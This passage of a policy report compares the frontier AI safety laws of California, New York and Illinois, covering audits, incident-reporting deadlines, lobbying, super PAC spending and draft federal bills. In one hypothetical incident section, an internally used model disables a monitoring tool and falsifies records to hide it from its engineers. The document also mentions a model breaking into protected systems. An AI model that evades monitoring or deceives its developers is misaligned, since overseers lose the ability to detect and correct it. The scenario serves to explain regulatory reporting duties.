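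The three states with frontier safety laws all have Democratic governors and legislatures, while the bill that failed under federal pressure came from a Republican in a Republican state. This fits Bullock's prediction, but one bill is weak evidence of a general pattern, and no Republican state had enacted such a law before the order either. Party loyalty may explain the difference better than money. Hochul could defy Trump with little political risk, whereas Utah's Republican leaders would have had to oppose a president of their own party over a bill they had doubts about.

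The order may have deterred other bills besides Utah's, but nobody can count the ones that legislators decided not to introduce. In February Axios found Republican-led states across the country pursuing AI transparency measures, and the memo to Utah gave their legislators reason to expect the same treatment. Model Republic reported that White House officials had also contacted legislators in Florida to oppose a package of AI protections backed by Governor DeSantis. The loss in Utah also hurt advocates in Congress, where a law signed by a Republican governor would have made frontier safety regulation harder to dismiss as a project of Democratic states.

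## 2026: Illinois adds audits, companies back matching laws, and the patchwork objection is tested

While White House officials were stopping a copy of SB 53 in Utah, Illinois legislators were working on a stricter version. Governor JB Pritzker signed their bill, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. According to Dougherty, the House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Democrats did not need Republican votes, but most Republicans supported the bill despite the Trump administration's opposition to state laws on AI developers.

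SB 315 repeats most of SB 53 and adds an annual outside audit, which California legislators had cut from their own bill. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois bill. It tested advocates' hope that a modest law in one state would lead to stronger laws elsewhere, and companies' warning that successive state laws would become an unmanageable patchwork.

### What SB 315 requires and when

The law covers the same models and companies as SB 53. The enrolled text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the property-damage threshold for a catastrophic risk at $1 billion, though Dougherty gives the figure as $1 million.

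They also disagree about when the law takes effect, because its duties begin in stages. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the effective date as January 1, 2027. From that day, a large frontier developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois until it has filed a statement naming its main owners and contacts and paid its share of the cost of administering the law. The duties to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and publish basic facts about new models also begin then, since they have no later start date. The safety framework and the audit become mandatory on January 1, 2028, which Dougherty gives as the start date for the whole law.

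The attorney general can seek fines from a large developer for skipping the audit, failing to report an incident, misleading the public about catastrophic risk or breaking its own framework. The state's emergency management agency, which administers the law, can also charge $1,000 a day for a missing or false ownership statement. Individuals cannot sue under the act.

Illinois also barred its cities from regulating frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as a ban on local AI regulation, but the clause covers only frontier models, so it would not stop Chicago from regulating how landlords use AI. Legislators accepted for their own cities the argument for uniform rules that companies make about the states. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the Illinois ban came with rules to replace the local ones.

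### How the audit works

Each year a large developer must hire an outside auditor that has experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict notes and copies.

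The auditor then signs a report on whether the company has substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks, model reports and truthful statements. The report must explain any material departures and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the executives responsible have real authority. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The act entitles state officials to the redacted copy, so they might need an investigation or a lawsuit to see the rest.

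For example, a company might promise in its framework that before every release it will test whether the model could help with biological weapons. The auditor can check whether the company ran the tests and acted on the results as promised. If the company ran them after the release, the attorney general would have evidence for a penalty. But the auditor does not have to judge whether the tests were any good or whether the company should have released the model.

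Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged to Dougherty that a company could do everything its framework promised and still release something risky. He called the law "a huge step forward" and said the next step was for outsiders to evaluate the risks themselves and judge when a model was ready for release.

The audit is therefore only as demanding as the framework, and xAI had already shown how little a framework can contain and still comply with SB 53. New York's requirement for detail may help, because a company that publishes one framework for all three states has to meet it, and the Illinois auditor would then have specific promises to check.

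### OpenAI's reverse federalism

OpenAI was more accommodating in Illinois than it had been in California and New York. In April 2026 one of its representatives told an Illinois Senate committee that the company was open to a coordinated approach by the three states. In May it endorsed SB 315, including its audit provisions.

That month Chris Lehane told Politico more about reverse federalism, his plan for matching laws in a "critical mass" of states. He thought large Democratic states would regulate AI anyway, and that companies could influence only what kind of rules those states chose. After Illinois, he expected the three laws to serve as templates for other Democratic states. He suggested that Republican states might emphasize children's safety more.

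Lehane modeled the plan on the similar state privacy laws that the industry had promoted. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because they kept individuals from suing, as the New York and Illinois AI laws also do. Lehane said the AI plan was different because OpenAI wanted rules strong enough to reverse growing public opposition to AI. The company has a commercial reason to want that, since people who distrust AI may refuse to use it or elect politicians who will restrict it.

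OpenAI's endorsement pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of Encode, who would have expected the company to push Illinois to match California and New York, without audits. He thought OpenAI's earlier state lobbying had looked "extremely reactive and haphazard" and that Illinois looked more like a deliberate reset. He also said there was something "genuinely tricky" about the company's position because, by his account, it had helped weaken the laws it was now asking other states to copy.

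After Illinois acted, the company tried to settle what the template would contain. Lehane's July post, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), listed published frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits as the essential elements. He warned that anything more risked "policy creep" and said states should leave national security decisions and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

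### Four more California bills

OpenAI had changed its position again by September 9. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed four California bills, some of which the company had not supported before, and cited the recent jump in what AI models could do. "Harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place," he wrote. Governor Newsom signed all four bills that month.

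SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a state commission on AI standards and safety and, according to CIO Dive, sets out how independent organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that the commission's safety standards are voluntary. The companion bill, AB 1405, sets up a state registry of AI auditors with rules on their independence and integrity. Newsom signed both on the day of OpenAI's announcement, and Anthropic had endorsed them the month before.

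On September 10, Newsom signed SB 1119, which protects children who use chatbots, along with 12 other bills on children's safety online. Legislators named SB 1119 after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The law limits the length of minors' chatbot sessions and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Companies that fail to act could be legally liable.

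AB 1864, signed on September 30, deals with one of the physical steps in making a biological weapon. Companies that sell synthetic DNA, or the machines that make it, must follow federal screening guidelines issued in 2024 if they do business in California. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) makes each "should" in the guidelines mandatory and sets penalties of up to $5,000 a day. It adopts only the 2024 version, so a weaker federal revision would not change California's rule unless the legislature adopted it.

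The four bills had already passed the legislature when OpenAI endorsed them, AB 1864 by 77 to 0 in its final Assembly vote. Newsom signed two of them within hours of the company's announcement. At most, the endorsements made his decision easier. They matter more as a public commitment, because in July the company had treated additions to the three core elements as a threat to the whole approach.

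### The case that state laws form a patchwork

Law firms described the same three laws differently. Davis Wright Tremaine called them "a de facto national compliance standard," while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues described an "emerging patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Both descriptions can be true, depending on whether a company looks at what the laws share or at what each one adds.

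Companies can argue that no legislature has to justify the combined cost of state laws, which is a better objection than their frequent complaint about the number of bills. Each state considers the cost of its own rule, which may be small. A company can comply with every law by following the strictest provision on each subject, but if New York is strictest on detail and Illinois on audits, the company ends up following a combination of rules that no legislature voted for.

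Laws that match when signed can also drift apart. New York's new office can write regulations, and California's technology department must recommend updates every year (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). Three attorneys general and three court systems will interpret the shared wording. By the time two states' laws contradict each other, a company may have spent years building systems to suit both.

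Security is another argument against a patchwork. Reports of critical incidents may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use, and every additional state office that holds them is another target. New York and Illinois both exempt these reports from public records laws, but that does not protect them from hacking. Illinois also restricts access to companies' reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to know.

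### Contradictory rules and merely different ones

State laws conflict when obeying one means breaking another. More often, they only differ. A company facing a 72-hour deadline in one state and a 15-day deadline in another can meet both by reporting within 72 hours. Laws can also duplicate each other, when two states require separate filings of the same information.

When Obsolete asked for contradictory state requirements, Neil Chilson cited 57 definitions of AI, which differ without contradicting each other. The differences can still be expensive for a small company, which may have to pay a lawyer to find out which laws cover its product, but they matter much less to a frontier developer.

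The three frontier laws define AI differently. Illinois borrows its definition from its law on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses, while New York defines an "artificial intelligence model." But nobody needs those definitions to know whether the laws apply, because all three use the same computing and revenue thresholds. They also share a definition of catastrophic risk and list the same four kinds of critical safety incident.

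| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with framework and audit from 2028 |
| Safety framework | Describes the company's approach | Describes "in detail" how it handles each risk | Describes the company's approach |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
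| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes, with monthly updates to the employee |
| Ownership statement and fees | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| New requirements come from | The legislature | The legislature or the new state office | The legislature |
| Local rules on frontier models | Not allowed | No provision | Not allowed |

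None of these differences forces a company to break one law to obey another, but some complicate compliance, as Gluck (2026) noted in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* even before Illinois acted. Specialists also have trouble keeping track. Levi and colleagues list a 100-person harm threshold and a $100 million computing threshold for New York, but both come from the version Hochul replaced.

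California, New York and Illinois can each treat compliance with an equivalent federal rule as compliance with some or all of their own laws, but Illinois does so only if the federal rule requires outside audits at least as demanding as its own. A federal rule without audits might therefore excuse a company that follows it from filing separate incident reports in California and New York but not in Illinois, unless the rule also preempted the Illinois law.

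### A serious incident on day 0

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, a large frontier developer discovers that a model its engineers use internally has been switching off a monitoring tool and giving them false records to hide it. Nobody was testing for this behavior, and the company concludes that it materially increases catastrophic risk. No one has been hurt. This is a critical safety incident in all three states, because each law covers a model that deceives its developer in this way.

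| Deadline | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, March 2, 9 a.m., only if someone is in imminent danger | Warn an appropriate authority | Warn an appropriate authority | Warn an appropriate authority |
| Thursday, March 4, 9 a.m. | No report due | Report to the office in the Department of Financial Services | Report to the emergency management agency and the attorney general |
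| Tuesday, March 16 | Report to the Office of Emergency Services | Already reported | Already reported |

The reporting period in New York and Illinois starts when the company has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for a full investigation. In a short report, the company must give the date, explain why the event qualifies and describe it plainly. The state reporting systems also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The company can send one document to all four offices on March 4 and amend it if it learns more.

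The extra paperwork costs little. If each additional filing takes 20 hours of staff and legal time at $500 an hour, three filings cost $30,000, or 0.006% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. Missing the deadlines in New York and Illinois could cost the company up to $1 million in each state for a first violation.

The greater burden is the lost time. A company that follows the strictest deadline has 3 days to report instead of the 15 California allows, while the same engineers may be trying to contain the problem. But the shorter deadline also gives officials information while it may still help them. California benefits too if the company sends every state the same report, although nothing requires the company to file early there.

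The audit could be a much larger expense. If it cost $3 million a year, that would be 0.6% of revenue for a company at the threshold, but only 0.03% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. If ten states each required a separate audit under different rules, the smaller company would pay $30 million, or 6% of its revenue, and the patchwork objection would be serious. If those states accepted a single audit, the cost would stay close to $3 million. This will soon be a practical question, since Lehane's September post mentions a Massachusetts frontier safety bill that also includes independent audits.

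These three laws require a framework, an audit or an ownership statement only from companies above the revenue threshold, so start-ups have less to fear from them than Lehane's July post suggests. He warned that differing state rules would divert resources at small companies in particular.

### What states cannot do well

A company audited under SB 315 chooses and pays its auditor. The law bans fees that depend on the result, which prevents the most obvious form of corruption, but the company can still hire a different auditor the following year. An auditor who wants to keep the contract therefore has a reason to treat a borderline departure from the framework as minor. Publishing redacted reports offers some protection, because outsiders may notice if one auditor never finds anything wrong.

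Public companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts. But after a series of accounting scandals, Congress created a federal board in 2002 to set auditing standards and inspect the firms. SB 315 creates no equivalent body and gives no state agency the power to write rules for how auditors do the work. It tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," which are well established for financial accounts but hardly exist for AI safety.

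Ninia Linero of the trade group TechNet said in committee that Illinois would be asking private companies to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. Part of her concern applies less to SB 315 than to a stricter law, because the auditor checks compliance with a written framework and does not have to decide whether a model is safe. But deciding whether a company has "substantially complied" with its promises still requires judgment, and two auditors could reach different conclusions from the same records.

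California's September laws may supply some of what Illinois lacks. AB 1405 will register auditors, and the commission created by SB 813 will write standards. Neither law requires frontier developers to be audited. A company could satisfy Illinois with an auditor registered in California who uses California's standards, but Illinois does not require this, and the standards are voluntary. Lehane said in September that OpenAI would prefer the federal government to require these assessments, because it could set consistent rules on auditors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information.

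The states also gave this work to agencies created for other purposes. California and Illinois chose emergency management offices, and New York chose its financial regulator. New York and Illinois charge developers the cost of running their laws, so a tight state budget need not leave their agencies without money. Hiring is harder because people who understand frontier models can earn far more at the companies they would oversee.

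State offices can receive reports, notice missed deadlines and sue companies that break published promises. They are much less able to tell whether a company has run the wrong test for biological weapons. A state could require better outside evaluations, as Wisor wants, but someone would still have to assess the evaluators' work.

### Whether matching laws serve safety or industry

Matching laws serve both safety advocates and companies, although the benefit to companies is more certain. A company can use one framework and one reporting system in three large states, and none of the laws makes it liable for releasing a dangerous model. It can also tell other legislatures that a workable standard already exists. As the privacy laws showed, companies that find the state rules acceptable may feel less need for a strong federal law.

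Safety advocates gained more than they would have from three identical laws. New York added a short deadline and the power to write regulations. Illinois kept the deadline and added audits, and California then began building a system for approving auditors. The states shared a set of definitions, which made it harder for opponents to complain about new ones. Having several laws also gives advocates some protection if one attorney general shows little interest in enforcement or a court strikes down one law.

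But when states match one another's laws, they also copy the mistakes. Illinois adopted California's list of critical safety incidents, with the same gaps that left the Hugging Face break-in outside California's reporting rules. Pritzker signed the bill in the same month as the break-in.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI has since asked California to broaden its law by requiring companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to notify any organization whose protected systems a model has broken into. If California agrees, its law will no longer match New York's and Illinois's, and companies that value uniformity will have to ask those states to become stricter or accept the difference. New York's office could probably add reporting duties by regulation, but Illinois would need a new statute.

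## To the November 2026 elections: costs in party politics, reputation and money

By the fall of 2026 advocates had frontier safety laws in three states, and OpenAI was asking California to strengthen one of them. Some people who share the advocates' fears still think the state campaign did too much harm. They say it tied AI safety to one party, gave opponents reasons to question the movement's motives, and drew money and attention away from Washington. But a rich industry would have resisted any serious attempt to regulate it, so advocates would have faced some of these problems even if none of them had gone to Sacramento.

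### Whether AI safety became a left-wing cause

The day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Dean Ball published *What Comes After SB 1047?* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He called the safety movement a long-term friend of technological progress, because its members were mostly pro-science and skeptical of heavy state control. He worried that the veto would push them into a broad campaign with unions, opponents of disinformation and people who simply disliked AI. Rob Wiblin, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, had asked publicly whether they should join such a "popular front." Ball admitted that this "could even work," but said it would also turn AI safety into "just another generic left-wing cause," which he thought would be a loss for the world.

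Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that the concessions in SB 1047 had won nothing from the industry. He asked Ball to show that some group of opponents would accept a slightly weaker version. Otherwise, he argued, advocates should take whichever deal was better, the one they could get from Ball's side or the one they could get from socialists.

Wiener's next bill came close to what Ball had recommended, and later votes give some idea of what moderation bought.

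| Vote | Result | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California Assembly, August 2024 | 48 to 16 | Two in favor, nine against |
| SB 53, California Senate, May 2025 | 37 to 0 | None against |
| SB 53, California Assembly, September 2025 | 59 to 7 | Four in favor |
| HB 286, Utah House committee, January 2026 | 8 to 0 | None against |
| SB 315, Illinois Senate, 2026 | 52 to 5 | Five against, most others in favor |
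| SB 315, Illinois House, 2026 | Unanimous | None against |

SB 53 did better in the California Assembly than SB 1047, the stricter bill. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the 59 members who voted for SB 53, including four Republicans: Dixon, Sanchez, Johnson and Jeff Gonzalez. Only two Republicans had voted for SB 1047. But 14 members did not vote on SB 53, which has the same effect as voting no because a California bill needs a majority of all members.

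SB 53 was more moderate than SB 1047 but met almost as much opposition in its final state Senate vote. SB 1047 passed its first Senate vote by 32 to 1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), and its last with nine votes against. SB 53 passed by 37 to 0 in May 2025, before Wiener rewrote it, and by 29 to 8 in September, according to LegiScan. Only Democrats sponsored the two bills.

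The Illinois vote is better evidence against Ball's fear, because most Republican state senators supported a bill stricter than SB 53 after Trump had told federal officials to fight such laws. The Michigan bill that included yearly outside audits also came from a Republican. In New York the hardest fight was among Democrats, who included both sponsors of the RAISE Act and the governor who weakened it.

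Alexander was right that concessions would not satisfy everyone. The White House objected to SB 53 and stopped a copy of it in Utah. But if he meant that concessions would win over nobody important, he was wrong, since Newsom signed the milder bill, Anthropic endorsed it, and Ball thought it might be worth passing.

Voters were less divided by party than politicians were. The joint poll that Ball helped to design in 2024 found strong support for SB 1047 among Republicans as well as Democrats. Politico reported in 2026 that Republican voters had major concerns about AI, particularly its effect on children's mental health. Legislators could act on that concern, which is separate from catastrophic risk, without regulating frontier models.

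The clearest partisan harm is that only states run by Democrats have passed frontier safety laws, but this may not last. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that by October 2026 Brett Guthrie, the House Republican who said in 2025 that the country should not regulate like California, had come to support a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue". A requirement that developers be able to shut down their models had been one of the most contentious parts of SB 1047. Any damage the state campaign did to the idea's reputation among Republicans was not permanent.

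### The dispute over coalition partners

Working in statehouses probably pushed the safety groups toward partners on the left. Democrats controlled the legislatures of California, New York and Illinois, where a large union's endorsement could sway legislators' votes. A campaign aimed only at Congress would have had to court Republicans from the start. Many of the movement's conservative allies joined later, through the federal fight over the moratorium.

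Alexander had not expected the left to want the alliance. Socialists, he wrote, used to accuse people who warned about AI of exaggerating its power for the companies' benefit, and he had taken this as an insult rather than a sincere belief. After SB 1047 he wondered whether some of them had meant it, and whether seeing the movement oppose large technology companies had removed their suspicion. He cited sympathetic articles in two socialist magazines, Jacobin and Current Affairs. He also noted that Garrison Lovely, who wrote the Jacobin article, was an effective altruist as well as a socialist, so the article was weaker evidence that socialists had changed their minds.

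These partners have their own priorities. The House Democrats who opposed SB 1047 complained that it largely ignored "demonstrable AI risks" such as discrimination, deepfakes and job losses. In The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*, Wiener called this "bad-faith whataboutism" and said that no members of Congress had lobbied against any of his other state bills. The magazine pointed out that California already had laws on several of the harms the members listed. Still, a legislator whose constituents were losing work to AI had some reason to ask why the state's most ambitious AI bill focused on other risks.

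The argument resurfaced in 2026, when some advocates considered giving up state laws in return for a federal safety standard. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* warned that abandoning the wider coalition would confirm critics' view of safety advocates as "conniving and in bed with industry." It also warned that advocates would then struggle to find partners for the next fight, when other worries about AI were likely to get much more attention than frontier safety.

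That last point can also support Ball's argument. If advocates need their partners because the public cares more about other issues, the partners will largely decide what the coalition campaigns on. In the fall of 2026, Democrats' ads focused on tax breaks for data center developers. One Montana ad, in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction, was unusual enough that reporters singled it out.

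This broader movement drew on concerns about electricity prices, jobs and children's use of chatbots, and the state safety bills did not create it. It includes people on the right as well as the left. Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, described a backlash that put the socialist senator and Trump's former strategist on the same side. A safety campaign based in Washington, too, would have had to decide how closely to associate with these people.

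### Charges of regulatory capture and fear-mongering

Opponents have accused the safety groups both of serving the largest AI companies and of trying to cripple them. In 2024 many critics called SB 1047 an attempt at regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Alexander thought OpenAI, Google and Meta's opposition to the bill disproved this, though Anthropic eventually supported it.

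David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, revived the charge in October 2025, about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. He wrote on X that Anthropic was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and was mainly to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. The text of SB 53 does little to support this, since its revenue threshold exempts nearly all start-ups from the heaviest duties. Anthropic did benefit from a law that required similar disclosure from its competitors, but having to publish a safety framework would not keep a rival out of the market.

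The New Republic questioned Sacks's motives, pointing out that he had pushed to let American companies sell advanced AI chips to China while the administration argued that state regulation would make the country lose its race with China. Wiener and Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, denied being hostile to AI, and Wiener called himself a "fan" of it.

Critics also looked at who paid for the campaign and who might profit. Opponents of SB 1047 accused Dan Hendrycks, founder of the Center for AI Safety, of a conflict of interest because he held equity in Gray Swan, an AI safety company. He gave up the stake. Alexander first wrote that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in equity, then corrected himself. The Gray Swan stake was worth far less, and the $20 million was xAI equity that Hendrycks says he turned down.

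Ball and others also pointed out that the groups shared donors, some of them connected with effective altruism. But most advocacy depends on a small network of like-minded donors, and the overlap does not show that these donors wrote the bills or that legislators voted to please them. A stronger complaint is that some of these groups can hide their donors while asking companies to be more transparent.

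Whether the charge of fear-mongering is fair depends on how likely an AI catastrophe is, and advocates would have faced it even if they had warned only Congress. Going to Congress would not have protected them from the charge of regulatory capture either, because a company that asks Congress for licensing, as Sam Altman did in 2023, invites the suspicion that it wants to keep competitors out.

### OpenAI's subpoena to Nathan Calvin

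In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the Assembly, a sheriff's deputy served Calvin at his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. According to The New Republic, the subpoena requested "all documents concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI." Calvin made the subpoena public in October, after the bill had become law.

OpenAI issued the subpoena in its court fight with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from restructuring its nonprofit. Encode had also challenged the restructuring, and Calvin led that work. He alleged that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics and to imply that Musk was behind them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company had good reason to ask who was funding Encode because it had entered the dispute on Musk's side.

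Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Encode's funding and any contact with Musk. It does much less to explain the demand for every document about SB 53, a state bill on catastrophic risk, which was not an issue in the Musk case. Encode objected to that part and did not hand over its communications about the bill. This does not prove that OpenAI meant to frighten the bill's supporters, but Encode, a small group with one general counsel, had to spend time on the demand in the last weeks of a legislative session.

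Only part of this resulted from Encode's work in the states. Encode would probably have received a subpoena over OpenAI's restructuring even if it had lobbied only Congress. But SB 53 led OpenAI to ask for more, and companies can see such demands as a cheap way to burden an opponent. The episode also brought Encode sympathy and press coverage.

### What the groups spent

Advocates' known spending on state lobbying is small. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for example, spent $139,139 on all its activities in 2023. A precise total for the campaign cannot be calculated because each state keeps its own lobbying records and many of the groups' costs, such as staff who organize volunteers or talk to reporters, may not count as lobbying.

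Known grants do not suggest that state advocacy took money away from federal advocacy. Open Philanthropy gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which worked mainly on federal policy. The grant averaged $1.5 million a year, more than ten times what the Action Fund spent in 2023. When the Center for AI Policy ran short of money, its director did not say that donors had favored state work instead.

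Staff time is a more plausible loss. The same few people at Encode and the Secure AI Project worked on bills in several states and also had to fight two federal attempts to override those bills. The time Calvin spent negotiating with Governor Hochul's office left him less time for Senate staff. But Congress had little to negotiate over in 2025 except preemption, so the meetings he missed might not have produced a law.

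Public First, a network of super PACs that supports AI regulation, spent roughly $13 million trying to elect Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, to Congress, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. That is more than 90 times what the Action Fund spent in all of 2023 and more than four times the grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose founder, Brad Carson, also leads Public First.

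Including the other super PACs on Bores's side, the total is about $18 million, according to a Politico tally cited by City & State (2026). The money came from groups with links to Anthropic and one funded by Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire. Donors might not have given the same sums to lobbyists or researchers, so the full $18 million should not be counted as money taken from other safety work. But even a small part of it could have paid for several state campaigns.

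WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* explains that a super PAC with ties to OpenAI attacked Bores for his work on state AI regulation in Albany, which prompted the Anthropic-linked groups to spend on his behalf. In that sense, working through state legislatures led advocates' allies into their most expensive contest, though a prominent sponsor of a federal bill could have been attacked in the same way.

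### Two state sponsors run for Congress

Bores and Scott Wiener announced their campaigns for the US House in the same week of 2025, more than a year before the election. Leading the Future, a super PAC network whose donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $100 million and spent about $8 million against Bores. Groups funded by Meta and Google spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature. KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026) found that tech-funded super PACs in the state mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe districts.

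Bores lost the Democratic primary in Manhattan on June 23, 2026, to Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly. With 85% of the vote counted, Lasher led 39% to 35%, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

Bores's loss was a setback for Public First but a poor test of whether voters wanted AI regulation, since Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers. Lasher also had the backing of Governor Hochul, the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and a super PAC with Bloomberg's support spent $10 million for him. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Calvin said that Bores had been polling in single digits until the industry attacked him, and that the backlash took him to "within a few thousand votes" of the seat.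 Calvin was hardly neutral, but the industry's money clearly made Bores better known. When Axios asked, Leading the Future did not claim credit for his defeat.

The race hurt the movement's reputation. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, presented it as a contest between two companies, and Lasher criticized the spending in his victory speech. Bores insisted that he had not run "to make a point about AI." Voters who saw the advertisements could reasonably conclude that AI companies on both sides of the race were trying to buy the seat. This supported the old charge of regulatory capture more than any provision in the state laws had.

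Wiener won the San Francisco House seat that Nancy Pelosi is giving up, although Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047, endorsed his opponent, city supervisor Connie Chan, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026). He led 55.46% to 44.54% when Chan conceded the day after the November 3 election, The Advocate's *Scott Wiener elected San Francisco’s first out gay member of Congress* (2026) reported. Both candidates were Democrats, and Wiener was already well known for his work on housing, so his win is weak evidence of a mandate on AI. But writing the country's most disputed AI bill did not stop him from winning in the city where many AI employees live. With his move to Congress, California's legislature is losing the author of both SB 1047 and SB 53.

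In Utah, Doug Fiefia won his June race for the state Senate after the White House had blocked his frontier safety bill. He had campaigned against money from AI super PACs and technology billionaires and promised to keep working on the issue. Axios concluded from the June primaries that challenging the AI industry was not "politically toxic." Fiefia's win may reassure Republican legislators considering such a bill more than the races in Manhattan or San Francisco do.

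### AI as a voting issue

Before the November elections, safety groups insisted that AI would sway votes, while industry groups accused them of preparing to take credit for other people's victories. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found some truth in both claims. Fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as the issue that would decide their vote, compared with 22% who named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem.

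Campaigns acted as though the issue mattered more than that. The House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI and data centers in its messaging for almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, ahead of crime. On the Republican side, a Trump-backed super PAC attacked Democrats over their links to data centers, and Florida's attorney general advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI.

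Carson explained that politics depends on "stitching together intense voters," even when they are few. Hashim and his colleagues compared AI to abortion and gun safety, which are seldom top issues for most people but can decide close races. This reasonably explains how a minority issue gains influence, but legislators cannot tell from it what those voters want. Someone angry about a data center's water use may have no opinion on safety frameworks.

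Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Hashim (2026) judged the next morning, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, that AI had not decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, but that the result made strong federal legislation much more likely. He thought members of Congress would now fear the industry's super PACs less, since the safety groups' candidates had done well and Leading the Future had lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina. Other reporters gave AI a larger role. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that anger over data centers had helped Democrats in key races, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democrats' victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

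These explanations can all be true, because AI was tied to concerns that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption. If they are right, frontier safety laws deserve very little of the credit. More than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centers passed, and voters could support them without having heard of SB 53.

The result ties the advocates' cause more closely to the Democratic Party than it was in 2024, mostly for reasons outside the advocates' control. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the party to divide over AI because very different kinds of Democrats won. Hashim estimated that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats. If so, they would still need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, and advocates would need the sort of Republican support they found in Illinois.

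## June to December 2026: Congress drafts federal bills that draw on the state laws

On June 4, 2026, a month before Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would put most of SB 53's requirements into federal law, license outside auditors and bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In July they and four colleagues introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, and in part to the Science Committee, on July 23, and that it was still pending in September. By early December, Congress had enacted no law on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

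These bills are the best available test of the hope that state laws would push Congress to act. Much of their text comes from laws in California, New York and Illinois, but their timing probably has more to do with Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed officials in Washington when the company announced it in April.

### What the June draft would have done

Obernolte's office presented the text as a discussion draft, which members publish to collect comments before introducing a bill (*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026)). The draft ran to 269 pages, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, and many of them dealt with schools, layoffs, cybersecurity and research. The frontier safety rules took up most of the draft's first title (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American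 Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

Large frontier developers, defined as in the state laws by revenue above $500 million, would have had to publish a safety framework and follow it. Smaller frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue would have had to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. The three state laws have no revenue minimum for these reporting duties.

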